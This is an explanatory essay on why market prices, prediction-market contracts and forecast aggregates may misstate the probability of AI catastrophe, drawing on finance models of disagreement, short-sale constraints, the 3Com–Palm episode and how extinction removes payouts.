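# Why markets and forecasting platforms may understate the risk of AI catastrophe

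## How prices and forecasts are read as probabilities

An aggregate forecast is one number that combines many people's beliefs about an event, such as the price of a contract on a betting exchange or the median of the probabilities given by a panel of forecasters. Journalists and economists have long used such numbers for elections and economic statistics. More recently, people have used them to argue about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to extinction (the death of all or almost all humans). Some cite low prices and low crowd forecasts as evidence that it will not. Others reply that nobody can profit from being right about the end of the world, so the price would be low whether or not the danger is real.

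The case for trusting prices is that investors lose money when they are wrong. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that investors have "skin in the game", so if they thought AI might transform the economy, asset prices should reflect it. Investors do seem calm about catastrophe. In September 2026, the week insiders at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked market professionals whether they cared. An analyst at S&P answered "No", and an investment officer at another firm worried far more about operational and security failures. But Peck also gives a reason to discount this calm, which is that an investor can't do much about the literal end of civilization.

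A month earlier, the writer Tom Chivers had made the same objection more sharply. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy, so betting against the stock market looks to him like a terrible idea. In the unlikely case that AI kills everyone, he adds, the bet would be pointless. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted this in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) and disagreed. He advises worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which gain value when share prices fall, because many bad scenarios include a panic in which the options pay out before everyone dies. This answers Chivers only for catastrophes preceded by such a panic. Cowen also observes that few worriers buy the options, and suspects that they are not really so worried. He may be right, but whatever their reason for not buying, prices do not reflect their stated beliefs.

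### Contracts, points and scores

Share prices and option prices reflect beliefs about AI together with beliefs about everything else. A prediction market isolates one event by offering a YES contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO contract, which pays $1 if it does not. One of the two must pay, so their prices sum to $1. If the pair cost 97 cents, anyone could buy both and make 3 cents.

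Suppose YES costs 20 cents and NO costs 80 cents. Ana thinks the event has a 30% chance and buys 100 YES contracts for $20. Ben thinks it has a 10% chance and buys 100 NO contracts for $80. The exchange holds the $100 and pays it all to Ana if the event happens, for a profit of $80, or to Ben if it doesn't, for a profit of $20. Based on their own estimates, Ana expects to collect $30 on average and Ben expects to collect $90, so each expects to gain $10. People who think the event is more likely than the price implies buy YES, and people who think it is less likely buy NO. The price settles where demand for YES matches demand for NO, which is why people read a price of 20 cents as a 20% probability.

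Ben had to commit four times as much money as Ana for the same expected gain. In general, at a price of p dollars, a YES buyer commits p and a NO buyer commits 1 − p (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). The difference hardly matters over a week, but it can move the price when the money stays locked up for years. Ben did not have to borrow anything, whereas a pessimist on the stock market usually has to sell borrowed shares (a short sale), which rules, fees or a shortage of lendable shares can prevent.

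Real-money markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket now trade billions of dollars a month, but very little of that is on questions about the fate of humanity. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. An exchange's total volume is therefore a poor guide to how much money backs any one of its prices.

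Prices on play-money markets, such as Manifold, convert to probabilities in the same way, but traders stake points with little or no cash value. These prices need not match those on real-money exchanges. In August 2003, for example, George W. Bush was a 67% favourite for re-election on a real-money market but an even bet on the play-money site NewsFutures (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Prediction Markets*, 2004). Yet over the 2003 American football season, the two kinds of market predicted games about equally well. Those questions resolved within days and gave traders constant feedback, which isn't possible for a question about the year 2100.

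On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, participants state probabilities instead of trading contracts. The site combines these probabilities into one number and scores each participant once the outcome is known. A participant can forecast 30% without risking any money or needing someone to take the other side of a bet.

What keeps her honest is the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who truly believes that an event has a 10% chance:

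| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states r, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², which is lowest when r equals q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, is also proper. It depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong incurs an infinite penalty.

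A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to maximize expected points, but people may want something other than points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, studied a football contest that used a version of the Brier score, told players that honesty paid best, and gave cash to the top three. About 40% of players still stated 0% or 100% in at least a tenth of their games, apparently hoping that bold guesses would lift them to the top. Those players did poorly, making up only 5% of the best-scoring twentieth. A proper rule also works only if forecasts are eventually scored, and a platform can award points on a question about extinction only if humanity survives.

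### When a price equals the average belief

The 20-cent price in Ana and Ben's example matches their average estimate of 20%, but that match depends on the numbers chosen. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) found that when traders disagree, a price generally reveals less than people had assumed.

In Manski's model, traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about the expected payoff, and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader spends the entire budget on YES if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and on NO otherwise. If 100 traders have $1 each and YES costs 20 cents, the market balances only when exactly 20 of them hold beliefs above 20%. Their $20 then buys 100 YES contracts, and the remaining $80 buys 100 NO contracts at 80 cents each. The price therefore equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it.

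This condition depends on how many traders buy each side, regardless of how confident they are. The 20 buyers of YES might all be certain of the event, or might all put it at 21%. The buyers of NO might all put it at zero, or all at 19%. The average belief could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. For a price B, Manski shows that the average belief lies between B² and 2B − B².

In Manski's model, a price of 1 cent is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%. The price can therefore be up to a hundred times the average belief, but it can never fall below half of it. Disagreement among traders in this model cannot explain why a market would understate a small risk tenfold, so that claim needs some further mechanism.

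Few people stake everything they own on a slight edge. In their 2006 paper Wolfers and Zitzewitz replaced Manski's traders with cautious ones who have logarithmic utility: each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

y × (q − B) / (B × (1 − B))

In this model, the number of YES contracts a trader buys at a given price is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price, and a negative number means buying NO. With $100 and a belief of 30%, Ana would buy 62.5 contracts at 20 cents, for $12.50. In Manski's model she would spend all $100 on 500 contracts. Strength of belief therefore affects how much traders buy here, unlike in Manski's model, and purchases of YES and NO balance exactly when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

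Weighting beliefs by wealth can move the price far from the average belief. If a trader with $900 puts an event at 1% and a trader with $100 puts it at 21%, the price is 3 cents, while the plain average of the two beliefs is 11%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz see a possible merit in this weighting, since people with a history of good judgment may grow richer and so carry more weight, but nobody has grown richer by correctly judging a question that has never resolved.

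Logarithmic utility is a special case. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, independently found that the gap between price and average belief depends on how cautious traders are and how widely they disagree. In simulations by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the gap was typically within one percentage point. They call that small, which is true for an election, but one point is half the price of a contract trading at 2 cents. The simulated gaps were also largest near $0 and $1, where contracts on rare disasters trade.

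The direction of the gap between prices and average beliefs also depends on how cautious traders are. Traders bolder than those with logarithmic utility pull prices toward 50 cents, which makes unlikely events look too likely. More cautious traders push prices toward the extremes, so unlikely events look less likely than people on average believe. The football data fitted the cautious pattern, although Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that this is not a robust way to measure caution. Their 2004 survey describes a case of the opposite pattern. In July 2003, with the S&P 500 share index at 985, traders on the exchange Tradesports offered $5 for a contract paying $100 if the index ended the year under 600. Prices in the much larger options market implied a value of about $1. The difference is an example of the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced.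 This bias is a reason to expect some contracts on catastrophe to be priced too high.

### Average belief and true probability

These points concern whether a price matches what people think, not whether people are right. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) dismissed Manski's result as a red herring on the grounds that advocates of prediction markets want a good predictor of the event, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining information predicts better. That is a reasonable defence for elections, because anyone can compare prices with results.

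The two benchmarks for a price or forecast are the average belief of the informed people behind it and the true probability, meaning the probability that all the available evidence would justify if weighed correctly. A price can match one without matching the other. In 2003 Tradesports ran contracts on whether weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq by set dates. Wolfers and Zitzewitz judge that the public information was of dubious quality and that the market was as easily misled as general public opinion. If so, aggregating the traders' beliefs perfectly would not have helped, because the beliefs themselves were mistaken.

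An aggregate forecast understates a risk when it falls below the average belief of the informed people whose views it combines. This definition compares the forecast with their belief, not with the true probability. If informed people's estimates average 10%, the market price is 6% and the true probability is 2%, the price is below their average but still overstates the danger. A crowd's average can be too high if, for instance, people who already worry about a risk are the most likely to make forecasts about it.

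Track records do little to settle which it is. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* imagines two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never states less than 1%. For the other to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. Those totals assume that they answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores alike, and tens of thousands of forecasts are enough under the Brier score, though that is still far more than any forecaster will make.

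### Extinction and survivable catastrophe

The model in which price equals average belief assumes that the event changes traders' wealth only through the bet itself. This assumption matters little for bets on football. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz note in their 2004 survey that price and probability can differ when an event also changes how much people value an extra dollar. A global disaster would change that value more than almost any other event would.

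Suppose everyone agrees that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and a YES contract pays $1 if it does. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to people after the disaster, because they had lost their homes and savings, they would pay about 18 cents for the contract, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If a dollar would be worth half as much, because there was little left to buy, they would pay about 5 cents. If the disaster would kill everyone, the contract would be worth nothing however likely the disaster was, because nobody would be alive to spend the payout.

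*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* points out that anyone can buy NO on extinction without fear of loss, since nobody would be around to tell them they were wrong. This can only lower the price. The price can be pushed in either direction for a survivable catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills a large share of humanity (often set at more than 10%) but leaves people who can still use money. In the essay's example, a plague kills half the world, so a buyer of YES would have only a 50% chance of living to collect, which lowers the contract's value. Survivors' need for cash would raise it. The value also depends on where the buyer lives. One Australian reader of the essay expected Australia's government to survive a nuclear war better than most, but hesitated to bet on one because the contracts pay in US dollars.

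The line between extinction and survivable disaster is not always sharp. According to *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, many disasters that threaten extinction would be survivable or would take time, as when a nuclear winter sets off one failure after another, and markets would probably, but not certainly, collapse afterwards. A contract on such a disaster might still pay someone who has time to spend the money.

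## When pessimists cannot sell short

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when shares are hard to borrow and sell short, their prices are too high, because optimists buy them while pessimists can only avoid them. If the pessimists are the people who expect an AI catastrophe, share prices will imply a lower probability of one than investors on average believe.

### Miller's argument

Suppose a share will be worth $100 if there is no catastrophe and $0 if there is one. Investors' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, so the average is 20%. Each investor can hold at most one share, nobody can sell short, and there are enough shares for a quarter of the investors.

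Someone who puts the risk at 5% will pay up to $95, and someone who puts it at 30% will pay up to $70. The shares go to the most optimistic quarter of investors, whose estimates run from 0 to 10%. The least optimistic of these buyers puts the risk at 10% and will pay up to $90, so that is the price. At $91 some shares would go unsold, and at $89 there would be more buyers than shares. Anyone who knew the two payoffs would read the price as a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is half the average belief. The price would stay at $90 even if the other three quarters of investors all raised their estimates to 90%.

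The gap between the price and the average belief depends on how scarce the shares are. If there are only enough shares for a tenth of the investors, the most pessimistic buyer puts the risk at 4% and the price is $96. With enough for half of them, the price is $80, which matches the average belief. With enough for three quarters, it is $70, which overstates the risk. So a ban on short selling makes a price too optimistic only if there are also few shares relative to the number of people who might want them.

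Now let each investor either hold one share or sell one short. Every short sale adds a share that another investor must hold, so holders must outnumber short sellers by a quarter of all investors. Five eighths therefore hold and three eighths sell short. The investor on the boundary puts the risk at 25%, so the price falls from $90 to $75. This is slightly below the average valuation of $80 because somebody still has to own the original shares.

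A market in YES and NO contracts has no initial supply of shares to sell, since every YES is matched by a NO. If the same investors each buy one contract, half must buy YES and half NO, so the YES price settles at 20 cents, matching the median belief, which here is also the average. If they each spent the same amount of money, as in Manski's model, the YES price would be about 29 cents, because a dollar buys more YES contracts than NO contracts at these prices.

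Real investors can buy more than one share, but caution limits them in a similar way, since the more they hold of one company, the bigger the discount they want before buying more. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, work out Miller's argument for investors of this kind. Suppose their valuations range evenly from μ − κ to μ + κ, and let a be the discount they require, as a group, for bearing the risk of all the shares. With free short selling the price is μ − a. Under a ban, if κ is larger than a, it is

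μ + κ − 2√(κa)

In the example, valuations run from $60 to $100, so μ is $80 and κ is $20. If a is $1.25, the ban raises the price from $78.75 to $90. If a is $5, the ban raises it from $75 to $80, which is the average valuation. A ban never lowers the price in this model, but it pushes the price above the average valuation only when κ is more than four times a. If κ is smaller than a, even the most pessimistic investor wants to own some shares at the market price, so the ban has no effect.

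Outright bans on short selling are rare, and the usual obstacle is the fee for borrowing shares. *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices* (Daniel, Klos and Rottke, 2023) models a market with equal numbers of optimists and pessimists. In this model, the price equals the average of their two valuations plus half the cost of borrowing a share. Suppose optimists value the share at $95, pessimists value it at $65, and borrowing one until the outcome is known costs $10. The price is then $85 instead of $80, and the implied risk is 15% instead of 20%. If borrowing is free, the overpricing disappears, however much the two groups disagree.

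### Buying in order to resell

In Miller's model, the price never exceeds what the most optimistic buyer thinks the share is worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that the price can exceed that value if investors expect to resell.

An example adapted from Lamont's *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing* shows how. Two groups of investors both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, so both value the share at $80. They disagree only about what a round of safety tests due next year will reveal. Both groups expect an 80% chance of good results, but the first thinks the tests will settle whether a catastrophe is coming, while the second thinks they will reveal nothing.

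If the results are good, the first group will value the share at $100 and buy it from the second. If they are bad, the first group will value it at nothing, but the second will still pay $80. Without short selling, the more optimistic group sets the price each time. Next year's price will be $100 with probability 80% and $80 with probability 20%, an average of $96. Both groups will pay $96 today. Someone reading that price would infer a 4% risk, although every investor believes the risk is 20%.

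In Harrison and Kreps's example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period. One group of investors expects dividends to come in runs, while the other thinks a dividend is fairly likely after a period without one. Just after a missed dividend, no investor would pay more than $1.45 for the share if they had to hold it forever, yet its price is $1.85. The second group buys at that price because it plans to sell to the first group as soon as a dividend is paid. Just after a dividend, the most anyone would pay to hold the share forever is $1.91, and the price is $2.08.

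The argument requires investors to foresee correctly how prices will respond to every turn of events, an assumption Harrison and Kreps themselves call heroic. It also has testable implications. Lamont points out that investors in such a market would say in a survey that shares are overvalued in the long run but unlikely to fall soon, and that they would trade heavily. Shares in internet companies were both highly priced and heavily traded in the late 1990s. Scheinkman and Xiong cite a finding that these companies made up 6% of the US stock market's value but 20% of its trading volume.

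Owning shares in AI companies therefore does not show that someone is unworried about catastrophe. An owner may expect a disaster in ten years and plan to sell in two.

### Traders who allow for the missing pessimists

Traders know that short selling is difficult, and sensible ones should take this into account. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, compare the market to a referendum in which people may only vote yes or abstain. If a simple majority of votes cast decides the result, yes will always win. But if everyone knows about the restriction, they can require a certain number of yes votes instead. Diamond and Verrecchia argue that rational traders make a similar adjustment by treating a lack of buyers as bad news.

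In one model of a short-selling ban, a share is worth $1 or $0 with equal odds. Some traders know which, and a dealer who doesn't know sets the prices. In one example, a trader arrives in half of all periods, half of the traders are informed, and half already own the share. With free short selling, a period without a trade means only that no trader arrived, so the dealer still values the share at 50 cents. Under a ban, it may also mean that a trader with bad news had no share to sell, so the dealer cuts the valuation to 45 cents. Averaged over all possible outcomes of a period, the valuation is 50 cents with or without the ban.

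The ban halves the chance of seeing a sale in any period, from a quarter to an eighth, so prices take longer to approach the truth, especially when the truth is bad. A fee that drives away only uninformed short sellers can make prices adjust faster, because the dealer then learns more from each remaining sale.

Bai, Chang and Wang (2006), in *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints*, show that a ban on short selling can lower prices. Investors who know that bad news may be hidden, but not how bad it is, face more risk, so cautious ones will pay less for a share. When the hidden information matters enough, this lowers the price more than the absence of short sales raises it.

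So theory alone does not settle even the direction of the bias, which depends largely on why investors disagree. Diamond and Verrecchia's traders disagree because some have information that others lack, and each would change their mind on learning what the others know. Miller's investors can see the same evidence and still disagree. People often behave like Miller's investors. *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices* describes classroom experiments in which economics PhD students guessed the number of jellybeans in a jar, and most kept their guesses after seeing one another's.

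Disagreement about AI catastrophe looks more like the kind Miller described, since most of the arguments are public and people who have read the same ones reach very different estimates. Staff at AI companies are an exception because they may know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Diamond and Verrecchia list company insiders among those whom rules or contracts can bar from selling short. With such private knowledge, the more likely result is that prices reflect bad news late.

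### Tests on share prices

If Miller is right, shares that investors disagree about and cannot easily short should do badly later, when the optimists turn out to be wrong. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina tested the disagreement part of this prediction in 2002. They measured disagreement by how widely analysts' forecasts of a company's profits differed. Shares in companies with more disagreement went on to earn lower returns, as Miller would predict.

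Johnson (2004), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, suggests a rival explanation for that result that doesn't require a short-sale constraint. Scattered forecasts may reflect uncertainty about what a company's assets are worth. Shareholders in an indebted company can lose no more than their stake but keep all the gains above the debt, so their shares resemble an option. As uncertainty grows, the option becomes more valuable and the expected return on the shares falls. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* used a measure of disagreement designed to exclude uncertainty and found that more disagreement went with higher returns, the opposite of Miller's prediction. The question is still open, and *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists studies on both sides.

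Disagreement is only one of Miller's two conditions for overpricing. The other is that the stock is hard to short. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu, 2006) tested both together, which is a better test of Miller than disagreement alone. It found significant overvaluation in companies with wide disagreement and tight short-sale constraints, but no systematic overvaluation where either condition was missing. This narrows the claim considerably, because a company that divides opinion but is easy to short should not be overpriced.

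Direct data on the cost of shorting show large effects. From 1926 to 1933 the New York Stock Exchange ran a central market for borrowing shares, and the Wall Street Journal printed the rates. Jones and Lamont, whose work Lamont summarises, used these lists to follow about 90 companies a month. A company was usually added when short sellers wanted to borrow more of its shares than were ordinarily available. Just before companies were added, their prices relative to the book value of their assets were 30% above normal, but nine months later they were only 5% above. Over the year after being added, their shares returned 1 to 2 percentage points a month less than those of companies of similar size. This gap was larger than the cost of borrowing the shares, so something besides the fee was keeping short sellers away.

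This kind of mispricing can last. In *The Dynamics of Disagreement*, Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2018) studied hard-to-short shares after large gains or losses and inferred that one group of investors overreacted to news and stayed biased for about five years. The traders in Diamond and Verrecchia's model would have corrected for such a bias immediately.

### 3Com and Palm

All these tests need an estimate of what a share should have earned, but one famous case needs only arithmetic. In March 2000 the network equipment company 3Com sold the public a small part of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. 3Com kept 95% of Palm and announced that it would give that stake to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, plus the value per share of 3Com's other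 assets, which included more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

Palm's shares closed their first day of trading at $95.06. The Palm shares behind each 3Com share were therefore worth about $145, but 3Com closed at $81.81. Taken literally, these prices meant that the rest of 3Com, a profitable company, was worth minus $22 billion. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times reported the anomaly the next day, but it lasted for months.

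To profit from the price gap, an investor had to buy 3Com, sell Palm short and wait, but Palm shares were expensive or impossible to borrow. Borrowing fees reached an annual rate of 35%. The gap closed as more shares became available to borrow, and by July short sellers had sold the equivalent of 147.6% of the shares issued. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again.

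Options on Palm allowed pessimists to bet against the company without borrowing its shares. Lamont combines a put option, a call option and a loan into a position that pays the same as a short sale held until November. In mid-March this implied a price of about $39 for Palm, while the shares traded at $55. Anyone who looked only at the share price would have missed this more pessimistic price. If a company is hard to short, though, its puts may be expensive too. Puts on Palm cost about twice as much as comparable calls, when they would normally cost less. This limits the usefulness of Tyler Cowen's advice that people worried about AI should buy puts.

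Palm shows that prices can be badly and visibly wrong, but it would be hard to show the same for AI catastrophe. The Palm error was visible because 3Com's shares provided a second price for the same asset. The return studies work because profits disappoint or frauds come to light within a few years. If investors underrate a catastrophe that has not yet happened, the shares will earn good returns until it does. We would therefore expect a record of high returns whether investors had judged the risk correctly or had ignored it and so far been lucky.

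### When pessimists could bet against mortgages

Pessimists gained a new way to bet against American mortgages in 2005, when banks standardised credit default swaps on them. A swap insures its buyer against a borrower's default, even if the buyer doesn't own the loan. By then, home buyers had been able to borrow more and more against houses for years. Fostel and Geanakoplos (2012) suggest in *Tranching, CDS, and Asset Prices* that this order of events helped cause first the boom and then the crash.

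In the main example, an asset pays $1 in good times and 20 cents in bad times, and investors range from very pessimistic to very optimistic. The investors' average estimate of the chance of bad times is 33%, which would justify a price of 73 cents. The table gives the price under four sets of rules and the chance of bad times that an outsider would infer from each price. The first price and the implied chances follow from the model's equations.

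| What investors can do | Price | Implied chance of bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Buy with their own money only | $0.83 | 21% |
| Borrow against the asset | $0.89 | 14% |
| Split the asset into parts that pay in good or bad times | $1.00 | 0% |
| Split the asset and also trade default swaps | $0.64 | 45% |

Borrowing raises the price because a smaller, more optimistic group can afford to own the whole supply of the asset. Splitting the asset raises the price further, since each part goes to whoever values it most. Swaps lower the price because optimists put their money into selling insurance instead of buying the asset. The investors' beliefs are the same in all four rows.

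With swaps, however, the implied risk rises to 45%, above the average belief of 33%. These investors, like Manski's, put everything they have on one side, so letting pessimists into the market removes one bias but does not guarantee that the price will match the average belief.

This historical account is plausible but unproven. The swaps market did grow late, but Fostel and Geanakoplos had no figures for mortgage swaps alone, and many other things went wrong between 2005 and 2009. They also say that swaps seem to appear in a market only once people recognise a serious risk of default. If so, prices are least informative about a risk before most people take it seriously, when a warning would be most useful.

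### Where the constraint applies to AI

On a prediction market, a pessimist about humanity can buy YES without borrowing anything. Miller's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a YES price on AI catastrophe is too low. There may be other reasons, such as that a payout would be worthless after extinction, but the cost of holding NO contracts for years pushes the YES price up.

In the stock market, the constraint varies widely between companies. Daniel and colleagues report that the average fee for borrowing shares in the smallest US companies (those worth less than $100 million) rose from about 2.5% a year in 2010 to over 30% in 2023. By then, almost half of all US shares cost more than 1% a year to borrow. But the listed companies that matter most for AI, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, are among the largest in the world, and Lamont notes that big companies'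 shares are generally easy and cheap to borrow.

At 0.25% a year, which Daniel and colleagues give as the ordinary fee, borrowing an $80 share for ten years costs about $2. Under the half-the-fee rule, that would raise the share's price by $1, and the implied risk in the earlier example would fall from 20% to 19%. For the industry's largest companies, short-selling fees therefore cannot explain why share prices would fail to reflect a large risk of catastrophe.

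Short sellers face other deterrents besides the fee. The lender can demand the share back at any time. Many institutions never sell short. Bai and colleagues cite a study in which about 70% of mutual funds said they were not permitted to. Selling short too early can also be ruinous. In October 2023, Daniel and colleagues noted that Nvidia's market value had more than tripled over the previous year. Someone who had sold $10,000 of its shares short a year earlier would have been down more than $20,000, even if they turned out to be right about the long run. These other deterrents are hard to quantify, but they probably matter more than the fee.

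Miller's argument fits private companies much better. OpenAI and Anthropic both became leading AI developers while they were private, when the public could neither buy their shares on an exchange nor borrow them to sell short. A private company's valuation comes from the investors who agree to put money in. If enough others invest, someone who declines because the company may help cause a catastrophe has no effect on the price, so the headline valuation reflects almost entirely what optimists think.

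A stock market listing does not immediately fix this. New companies are hard to short, and Daniel and colleagues call Miller's argument a leading explanation for the poor long-run returns of newly listed shares. Insiders usually have to keep their shares for a period after the listing, and *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* models a market in which few shares trade until that period ends. In the example at the start of this section, a company that released only enough shares for a twentieth of investors would trade at $98, implying a 2% risk. Once insiders had sold enough to supply a quarter of investors, the price would fall to $90 even though no investor had changed their mind.

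### Catastrophe and profit in one price

The examples so far have assumed that everyone agrees what the share is worth if there is no catastrophe. For a real AI company, that is the main thing investors argue about. If V is the value of the share without a catastrophe, W is whatever remains for shareholders after one, and q is the probability of catastrophe, then

price = (1 − q) × V + q × W

If W is zero, a price of $90 is consistent with a V of $90 and no risk, a V of $100 and a 10% risk, or a V of $150 and a 40% risk, so the risk cannot be inferred from the price alone. W may also be above zero, because a company can survive a disaster that kills a great many people, and its shareholders do not bear most of the harm.

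The same news can also raise both expected profits and the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company builds a much more capable system than anyone expected, and investors raise V from $100 to $150 and q from 10% to 30%. The share price rises from $90 to $105 even though q has tripled.

This complicates Miller's argument in a way his own examples do not. Suppose one investor thinks AI is mostly hype and puts V at $90 and the risk at 1%. Another thinks AI will transform the economy and might well destroy it, and puts V at $160 and the risk at 40%. The first values the share at about $89 and the second at $96. If short selling is impossible and shares are scarce, the second investor ends up owning them. The price is then above the average valuation, as Miller said, but the investor who set it sees a much higher risk of catastrophe than the one who stayed out. She would not want to sell short even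 if borrowing shares were free.

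## Contracts that nobody can collect on after extinction

A pessimist who cannot sell a company short can still buy YES on a prediction market. But if the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody can collect on the contract, which lowers its price.

### What a trader will pay

Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of a 6% chance of a survivable one and a 4% chance of extinction. Clara is thinking of buying a YES contract that pays $1 in either case. She gives no weight to money in worlds where everyone is dead. Ignoring interest, her position at a price of p dollars is:

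| Outcome | Probability | Clara's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 90% | −p |
| Survivable catastrophe | 6% | 1 − p |
| Extinction | 4% | does not matter to her |

Clara breaks even on YES at the price p where 0.06 × (1 − p) equals 0.90 × p, which is 0.06/0.96, or 6.25 cents. At any higher price she would rather buy NO, which then has a positive expected return. If all traders think like Clara, the YES price settles at 6.25 cents, even though they all believe the risk is 10%.

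For any event E, the same steps give

highest price for YES = P(E and no extinction) / P(no extinction) = P(E | no extinction)

The last expression is the probability of E given that humanity survives until the contract pays. If E is extinction itself, that probability is zero. At a YES price of 1 cent, Clara could buy NO for 99 cents and make a cent in every world she cares about. She would do this even if she thought extinction was 90% likely.

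This result depends on what else Clara could do with the money. In the table, her stake costs her nothing if everyone dies, which is right if she would otherwise have left the money in a savings account until then. If she would have spent it on a holiday, she gives up the holiday in all three outcomes. YES is then worth 6 cents to her and NO is worth 90 cents. The pair is worth 96 cents to her, but the exchange has to collect a dollar for it. If everyone were in her position and agreed on the odds, nobody would trade.

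For a contract on extinction alone, someone who would have to give up a holiday to trade would pay nothing for YES and at most 96 cents for NO. She would therefore not help push the YES price below 4 cents, which matches the true probability, but she would not buy YES at that price either. Traders with idle savings would keep buying NO until the YES price was close to zero.

The price result takes Clara's beliefs as given, and she puts extinction at 4% throughout. People sometimes describe it as an anthropic effect, after the branch of philosophy that asks what we can infer from the fact that we exist. One anthropic argument holds that deadly asteroids look rarer in history than they are, since no one could be here to study an impact that had killed everybody, but that argument is about what Clara should believe. A bookmaker who refunds all bets on an abandoned football match creates the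 same price effect. The odds then reflect each team's chances if the match is finished, even though everyone knows it may not be and expects to be alive either way.

### What a dollar is worth to the survivors

Clara's 6.25 cents assumes that a dollar is worth as much after a survivable catastrophe as it is without one. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* gives the general rule: *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in it, then divides by the total over all outcomes. Extinction drops out because an extra dollar there is worth nothing. If a dollar is worth m times its normal value to survivors, the price is

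0.06m / (0.06m + 0.90)

With m = 2, the price is 11.8 cents, which overstates the true 10% risk. With m = 0.5, it is 3.2 cents. The table gives the price for different values of m and chances of extinction, holding the total risk at 10%.

| Chance of extinction | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3 cents | 10 cents | 18.2 cents |
| 4% | 3.2 cents | 6.25 cents | 11.8 cents |
| 8% | 1.1 cents | 2.2 cents | 4.3 cents |
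| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two effects cancel when m equals the total risk divided by the survivable part. In Clara's case that is 10/6, or about 1.7. If extinction accounted for 8 of the 10 points, m would have to be 5.

Standard finance gives reasons to expect a high m. *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* (Seo and Wachter, 2016) uses a model of economic disasters in which the value of an extra dollar depends on how far consumption falls and how much people dislike risk. If consumption halves, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with logarithmic utility, and eight times as much to someone whose relative risk aversion is three times as high. With m = 8, Clara's contract would trade at about 35 cents, more than three times the true risk.

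Market data also point to values above 1, at least in ordinary bad times. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) estimate that insuring the debt of large American companies cost about 2.9 times the expected loss, because companies tend to default when money is scarce. The estimate depends on their assumptions about how share prices behave.

But this assumes that survivors can still use dollars. If the chance that they can is one in four, an m of 8 falls to 2. If the chance is one in sixteen, m falls to 0.5, and the contract understates the risk by two thirds. Nobody has good evidence on what that chance would be after a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or more, and it would differ between a pandemic and an AI that had taken control of the banks.

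The ratio m also depends on how much money would be worth if AI goes well. If everyone would be rich in that case, an extra dollar would be worth little, which raises m and the price of a contract on a survivable catastrophe, but the price of a contract on extinction alone stays at zero.

### Contracts on other events

Extinction can also distort the price of a contract on something else, if the event makes extinction more or less likely before the contract pays. The formula for the price can be rewritten as

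P(E) × (1 − P(extinction | E)) / (1 − P(extinction))

One published calculation applies this to a market on the next James Bond. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction before the producers name the actor, but only a 5% chance in worlds where they would choose a Briton, perhaps because those worlds are calmer. A contract that pays out if the actor is British is then worth 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, times its usual price, so it rises from 67 cents to 71.

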